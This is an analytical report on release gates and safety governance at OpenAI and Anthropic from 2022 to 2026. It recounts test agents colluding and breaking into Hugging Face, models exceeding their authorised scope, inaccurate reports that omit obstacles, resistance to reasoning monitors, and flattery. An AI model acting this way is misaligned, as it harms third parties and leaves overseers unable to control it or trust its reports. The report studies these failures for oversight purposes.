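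OpenAI also had reasons to be careful about treating daily return visits as a benefit. The GPT-4o system card had described testers who seemed to form bonds with the model, one of whom wrote "This is our last day together", and promised further study. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does make a rising return rate an ambiguous sign of benefit. OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

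The formal safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, not on flattery. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. Earlier that month, it had also dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, but an unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped HH, because the persuasion tests for GPT-4o had measured changes in political opinions, and a chatbot can flatter people without changing their political opinions.

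OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but this doesn't count as a safety check delaying a release because the update had already reached the public.

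The version OpenAI restored, GG, was also too sycophantic. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for the problem, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So the company again accepted some sycophancy in return for benefits it could measure, this time after the public had complained.

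HH was available for less than a week. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues identified almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. Most of these cases probably involved other versions, and Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out. HH was so obviously flattering that users forced OpenAI to act. The milder sycophancy of earlier versions may have done more harm because it lasted longer.

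### What OpenAI promised to change

In its review, OpenAI said it would:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block launches over false statements, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests and user trials
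- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch
- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

There is reasonable evidence that the new attention to sycophancy affected how OpenAI built its models. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main improvements. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

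It is harder to show that OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour, because a better model may never need blocking. In the clearest public example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over deception. The cancellation fits OpenAI's promise but came almost seventeen months after it, and there appears to be no earlier public case.

Commercial pressure continued after the review. Some users disliked GPT-5, so OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4o again and promised to make GPT-5 "warmer", Information Age reported. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, though restoring the older model can be defended as letting adults choose. In October 2025, Turley warned staff of severe competition and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the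 year.

### Whether another structure would have helped

Giving the Safety Advisory Group a veto probably wouldn't have stopped the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The group rated the model "medium", which allowed a release, and even the unhappy employees expected it to pass. A veto would have helped mainly if the members had used it to demand more time.

Giving more reviewers a veto can't fully make up for a rushed review, because the rush makes every reviewer less reliable. Suppose a reviewer approves 30% of unsafe models with enough time and 50% when hurried. Two independent reviewers who can each veto a release would then let through 9% of unsafe models with enough time and 25% when hurried, or more than 25% if both rely on the same unfinished tests.

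Someone with authority over the date would have been more useful. Murati seems to have had this power informally, since she had delayed earlier launches, but she no longer had it when the date mattered most to the company. OpenAI could also have reversed its fallback plan, which, as the preparedness team's representative described it, was to launch the newest version unless the tests found something alarming. If the older version had been the default until staff completed and verified the tests, OpenAI could still have held its event on 13 May, and those who wanted the newest version would have had the burden of proof.

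In April 2025, a veto for the Model Behavior team might well have delayed HH, if its members had felt sure enough to use it. Such a veto could also cause many needless delays, since testers may often feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often this happens. A more modest power would let the team require the company to investigate a doubt before launch. A week might have been enough to build a rough test for flattery, and users would meanwhile have kept a version that already worked.

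A central safety team with a veto would not necessarily have done better. The update went through something close to a divisional structure, in which a product group judged its own work partly by how often users returned. But a central team that checked only whether the model helped with weapons or cyberattacks would have approved HH too. OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch addresses this gap. However, OpenAI did not specify in its review who decides when a tester's doubt is serious enough to block a launch, and that person could still be someone whose success depends on the number of daily users.

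## OpenAI in 2026: the board's safety committee and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Fifteen days after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the first members, so he helped review his own decisions. By June, according to OpenAI (2024), six of the committee's ten members worked at the company (Altman and five senior staff).

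The committee first spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. One result was that Altman and the other staff left the committee in September 2024, which made it more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests for major releases. The committee would, "along with the full board", have the authority to delay a release, which left it unclear whether the committee could do so alone.

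### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit still appoints and can remove the company's directors. In return, OpenAI agreed that the safety committee would belong to the nonprofit's board and could require the company to reduce risks, if necessary by halting a release. When the company's own directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

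Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he can attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements probably made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI would now have to break or renegotiate an agreement with two states to do so.

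It is less clear whether the committee has a strict veto. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements gave the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If every release counts as such an action, no model can launch until the committee agrees. Otherwise, the committee has to order a halt, so it must learn about a problem in time. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what "safety and security" covers.

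### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered on 12 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or data before its final review, and that OpenAI had not pushed back.

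This is the best evidence that anyone other than the chief executive has delayed a release at OpenAI. Kolter was under oath, and his mention of a "final review" suggests that at least some models go to the committee before launch. But he had an obvious interest in showing that his committee works, and he didn't say publicly which models it delayed, when, or for how long. One of them might be the open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in July 2025, but there is no direct evidence. The delays may have come before the agreements with the attorneys general, so they don't show that the agreements made a difference.

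The requests for data may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee member can ask for another test without accusing anyone of building a dangerous model, and the company then has to produce the evidence before it can launch. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's leaders may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that did the company little harm.

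### What the committee may lack

Not For Private Gain welcomed Kolter's testimony but doubted that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, could oversee the company properly. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee, although it had hired people to give out grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had its own safety research staff, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety".

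The lack of staff seems the most serious of these problems. The committee can ask for more data, but if it has no staff, somebody at the company chooses what to send and how to present it. Kolter is well qualified to find flaws in the tests he sees, but he is less likely to notice that a test was never run. OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which gives members a source of information besides the company's leaders. The company may also lend them staff without announcing it. Nathan Calvin, one of the lawyers behind the report, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire people.

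The critics also object that everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter sits on the company's board too. OpenAI had agreed that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who served only the nonprofit, but it had not named one by September. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

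One advantage of overlapping boards is that a director who attends the company's meetings will hear about a launch early. The overlap matters most if the committee decides by majority, because in November 2025 three of its four members also sat on the company's board and could have outvoted the fourth. The document that defines the committee's authority is not public, and outsiders don't know how it votes.

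### The tests that continued

OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 happened during testing, so the committee's powers over releases did not help. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's technical report, news coverage and a conference talk by OpenAI researchers. According to the timeline, about 700 AI agents (copies of models working on their own tasks) took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

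OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. A team noticed this in May but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' cyber abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The attack followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

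The people who responded on 27 June advised against stopping, but OpenAI has not publicly said who accepted that advice or approved the restart. It is also unclear whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier problems. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could have asked for a halt. But its usual opportunity to intervene is the final review before a release, and no release was imminent. The activity was also a safety test, which may have made staff less likely to see it as dangerous.

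"Not required" implies that only stopping a test needed a justification. Thiokol's engineers similarly had to justify delaying the Challenger launch the night before it. OpenAI has since made pausing the default for the most serious warnings. Under rules it described on 18 August, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert if its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

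This rule would probably have stopped the test in June if the monitoring had produced an alert, but the systems that monitor models' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

The Hugging Face incident prompted at least some of OpenAI's new safeguards, since OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its systems. OpenAI had earlier told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That may be true of measures it had already planned.

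In a separate dispute in July, OpenAI denied reports that it had broken up its preparedness team, the staff who run its dangerous-capability tests. The head of safety systems also announced his departure days before the attack. OpenAI was still testing models for dangerous abilities in early August, but that doesn't show whether the testers still had a leader of their own who could take an objection to Altman. A reorganisation could weaken that access even if all the tests continued.

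### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, which suggests the government had not ordered the delay.

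By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough. It released the model two days later, exactly four weeks after the August finding, with the limits on access and cyber abilities described earlier. OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of the release, but it had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was.

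OpenAI had some good evidence for going ahead. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

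OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that most of the evidence for this came from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely to break security restrictions overall. Two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed concern about the decline, and Forkast described their comments as internal dissent.

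According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Still, the model's score of zero on OpenAI's own test evidently did not show that it would stay within its limits elsewhere.

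### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the same day. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its actions. These faults are worse together, because a user may depend on the agent's own report to find out that it has exceeded its instructions.

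Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, so the fault was closely tied to an improvement. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. The difference is small in practice, since OpenAI abandoned this version but kept its base model for later versions.

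Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI has not said publicly who made it. Under the company's written rules, it would have been Altman or someone he designated. It is not public whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation, whether Kolter's committee asked for it, or whether anyone argued for a release. OpenAI also did not say how much worse the scores were or what score would have been good enough.

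The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception, but it may have given OpenAI a formal reason to stop. On 1 September the company wrote that a model with critical cyber abilities needs protection against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users, and that alignment is the main part of that protection. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra, a greater tendency to exceed its instructions would have weakened a safeguard that the framework requires. OpenAI has not said that it reasoned this way.

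### Why OpenAI cancelled it

The committee's formal powers may explain the cancellation, but there is no direct evidence that it used them. Critics had just published a report doubting the committee's independence, so OpenAI had a good reason to mention any role the committee played, though confidentiality may have prevented that. The powers could also have had an indirect effect, if Altman expected the committee to reject the model and preferred to cancel it himself.

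The evidence for pressure from staff is better, since the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. But staff had also objected to the hurried tests of GPT-4o and to the release of o1, and OpenAI launched both. This time the researchers had results showing that the new model was worse than one already on sale, which is much harder to dismiss than a complaint about too little time.

Recent incidents probably made the results more alarming. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. In one case, agents accessed Australian government medical data, and OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell officials, according to Jackson. If OpenAI had then released a model that scored worse on staying within its authorised scope, it would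 have found the next such incident very hard to defend.

Political attention was also high. In August, American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI and other AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported four California bills. AI executives were due to meet President Trump on 29 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend.

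A company that asks for regulation and a slower pace would look inconsistent if it launched a model that had failed the company's own standard. But the date of the meeting is weak evidence of why OpenAI cancelled the model, because the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news and OpenAI has not said when it made the decision. The meeting might explain only why OpenAI confirmed the report so readily, and not the cancellation. The incidents also caused much of the political pressure, so the effects of the two can't be fully separated.

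The cancellation was also a fairly small setback for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better model than they would have with an October launch. Other work on the 6.1 series continued, and OpenAI published a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The company may well have known in September that a replacement would be ready soon, but it still lost a new product just before its developer conference.

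The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Researchers found that the model behaved measurably worse in ways that had just caused real incidents, and a successor model let OpenAI act on that finding without serious harm to its business. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can stop a release over safety, but weak evidence that its committee or written rules would stop a release that mattered more to the business.

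### GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two measures

If the two regressions were enough to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, one would expect its successor to have fixed them, but the published results are mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, in which OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting what they had done.

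The table shows how each Astra model compared with an earlier one in OpenAI's tests. A dash means the company's public summaries give no result.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its predecessor | GPT-6 Astra |
| Staying within authorised scope | Better | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests |
| Reporting its work accurately | – | Worse | More likely to omit known obstacles |
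| Resistance to monitoring | Higher | – | Higher in some tests |
| Outcome | Released 3 September with limits | Cancelled 28 September | Released 17 November |

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have returned to roughly GPT-6 Astra's level on scope, though a summary of "most" tests could hide a poor result on one. It still reported less honestly than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "Blocker Deception", which apparently refers to this behaviour. This may not be the test that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, because an agent can describe all its actions correctly and still fail to mention an obstacle. But the two tests are similar enough that OpenAI should explain why one model failed and the other passed.

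Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra's decline was much larger, or its two faults were unacceptable only in combination. OpenAI might also have relied on stronger monitoring, or it may have applied a looser standard because it had already given up one launch. The company has published neither a comparison between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 nor a pass mark for either measure, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Setting a pass mark in advance would also let the safety committee check a score against it without having to judge how bad a regression was.

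In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz called the model "pretty misaligned" and wrote that it commonly drifted beyond what users had asked for. This is one commentator's judgement, and some of the complaints he describes are more about usefulness than safety. But drifting beyond a request resembles the scope problem that contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation.

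Outside testers had more influence on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-4o, which outside organisations were still assessing after its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the finding concerned a backup protection. There is no sign that it affected the release date, but it came early enough for OpenAI to change the model before the launch.

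## Anthropic: restricted and delayed models, 2022 to 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company held back its first chatbot, Claude, in 2022, limited a later model to selected organisations in April 2026, and announced three further delays in November 2026. Its published rules don't appear to have required most of these decisions, so the decisions depended heavily on what its leaders believed at the time.

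### Several parties or one group of founders

Anthropic's formal rules have some features of a consensus-seeking structure. In May 2025, its policy gave both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer a role in approving releases. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

No single founder controls the shareholders' votes either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its November stock market listing, describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The seven co-founders own this share jointly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in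 the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

The evidence for founder control is stronger. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, are both co-founders. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer in May 2025, is also a co-founder. Both approvals therefore came from a small group who had left OpenAI together and shared a strategy for years, so the second was probably not very independent of the first.

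Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but doing so won't reduce their votes. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

Anthropic is probably best described as controlled by a group of founders, with Amodei as the most powerful member. He is easier to remove than a founder who personally holds most of the votes, because the directors can dismiss him. How much easier depends largely on whether the trust would ever choose directors willing to do that.

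### What the trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the board. It has no vote on other shareholder matters. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can also stop company decisions. Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust something close to a veto in one situation. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that doing so adds little to existing risk, for example because competitors' models are just as dangerous. However, Anthropic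 writes the report, so the company largely decides whether it is relying on that argument.

In April 2026, the trust gained its powers over outside reviews of risk reports, and Anthropic promised it regular briefings. But the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a review could easily reach the trustees after a model's launch.

To stop a release that the chief executive wants, the trustees would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is slower than an order to halt from OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic's directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of others it affects, whereas OpenAI's directors must set stockholders' financial interests aside when they decide on safety.

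The trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board as of early October 2026. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not appointed a replacement. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He could therefore have prevailed against all the trust's directors on a question such as a release date, although he presumably couldn't break a tie over his own dismissal.

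Outsiders couldn't fully assess the trust at that point because its governing agreement was still unpublished. The agreement might, for example, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust would be weakest in a dispute where the staff supported the founders. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that an employee revolt and investor pressure helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI within days of his dismissal. If the trust replaced Amodei, it might face the same reaction.

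Four people served as trustees in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though trustees who can choose outside reviewers need to know when to ask for a review, but don't need to evaluate every test themselves.

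### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). TIME later reported that Anthropic wanted more internal testing and feared starting a race to build more powerful systems. The trust and the safety policy did not exist yet, so Amodei and the other founders almost certainly made the decision.

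This is a borderline case of a safety check delaying a release. Anthropic had safety reasons, but it did not publish a test result showing that Claude was dangerous. It seems to have worried mainly about how competitors would respond, which no test of the model could have settled.

The decision is still better evidence of concern about safety than Google's refusal to release LaMDA. Google had a search business to protect, while Anthropic was a young company that could have used the revenue and attention. But nobody yet knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have underestimated how much it would give up by waiting.

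Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month that Google opened Bard to the public. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This was consistent with its original reasoning, because holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race that OpenAI had already started. But it also meant that a competitor's launch had removed one of the main reasons for waiting.

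### Claude Opus 4 and the security standard

Anthropic had written rules for such decisions by the time it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched dangerous abilities with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, which no earlier model had needed.

The evidence came mainly from tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule this out. Amodei and Kaplan, who had authority over the decision under the policy, treated this uncertainty as enough to require stronger protections.

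Anthropic had outlined the protections in October 2024. Programs called classifiers would scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material immediately. Other programs would look for threats more slowly and thoroughly, and staff would respond quickly when somebody found a way around the safeguards. Customers who needed fewer restrictions, such as for safety testing, would have to pass extra checks. The Opus 4 launch counts as a restricted release in a narrow sense, because anyone could use the model but Anthropic limited what it would do.

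The ASL-3 rules also covered theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to run a copy. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote about whom its security had to stop. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a revision Anthropic called minor.

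The change is defensible because employees need access to a model to work on it, and stopping a skilled insider is much harder than stopping an outsider. A standard that no company can meet isn't very useful. But if Anthropic thought the old standard was unrealistic, it could have said so well before it had a model that needed to meet it. It isn't clear whether Opus 4 would have failed the earlier standard, or whether Anthropic would then have delayed the launch.

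The change also shows how a company can follow its rules and still weaken a safety check. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The two executives who judged whether a model met the standard could also propose lowering it, though the board had to agree. A rule that any reduction applies only to later models would remove much of the temptation to lower the standard so that a current model passes.

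### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. But it allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

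Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, but protection against theft by the most capable governments became a recommendation for the industry.

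Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while less careful companies continued might not make the world safer. Those companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, also argued that some of the strongest security standards weren't achievable at the time.

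Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It responded to the doubt by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. But the people making the judgement knew that deciding the model had reached that level would create much more work for the company.

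Version 3 replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3 as published in February, reaching the threshold required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, goals that the company describes as "no hard commitments". By November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This is some evidence that lower stakes make a company more willing to admit what its models can do, though the models may also have improved so much that Anthropic could no longer plausibly deny it.

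Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. Their main objections were:

- Anthropic became more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted far more criticism than publishing a worrying report.
- People who had taken the promise as binding lost trust in the company.
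- Competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.
- Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring the board to approve releases of very capable models.
- The company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

They also argued that if the industry's problem is that nobody can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

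Williams and Freund noted in Anthropic's favour that it had not weakened any existing protection and had promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. In its new risk reports, Anthropic explains why it decided to go ahead with development and release, and it covers internal models that pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

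Their argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about safety. Even an unreliable promise can help someone inside a company who wants a delay, because colleagues have to explain why they are breaking it. Before Version 3, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Under Version 3, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead, so someone at Anthropic who wants stronger safeguards has more to prove.

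In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development "in any circumstances" in which it deemed a pause appropriate. This leaves the decision to its leaders' judgement, as is usual in a founder-centric structure.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's leaders used that judgement the same month, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. This is the clearest example of a release gate preventing a public release at Anthropic, because the company had a finished model that many customers would have paid for and cited a specific danger as its reason for restricting it.

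In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic did not invent the danger, though it may have benefited from the publicity about a model too dangerous to sell.

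The safety policy doesn't seem to have required this restriction. It had never made cyberattacks a formal risk category, though earlier versions listed them as an ability under assessment. Version 3 removed that reference two months before Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic could therefore have released the model without breaking its policy. OpenAI, by contrast, had a written threshold for cyber abilities when it restricted GPT-6 Astra in September. It is unclear who at Anthropic made the decision or whether the trust had any part in it.

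On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction on Mythos Preview had given defenders about two months to fix flaws and Anthropic time to prepare its safeguards.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government removed models already on sale within days, which the trust has no direct power to do. But the withdrawal doesn't count as an example of Anthropic's own safety checks working, and it doesn't prove that the company had been careless, since a government may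 restrict exports for reasons besides safety.

### Three delays in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei published an essay proposing federal laws on AI safety and describing what Anthropic had done voluntarily. He disclosed three delays, which affected different stages of development:

| What Anthropic delayed | How long | Stated reason | Did a release gate hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | Only if it changes the release or its date |
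| General release of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Yes |
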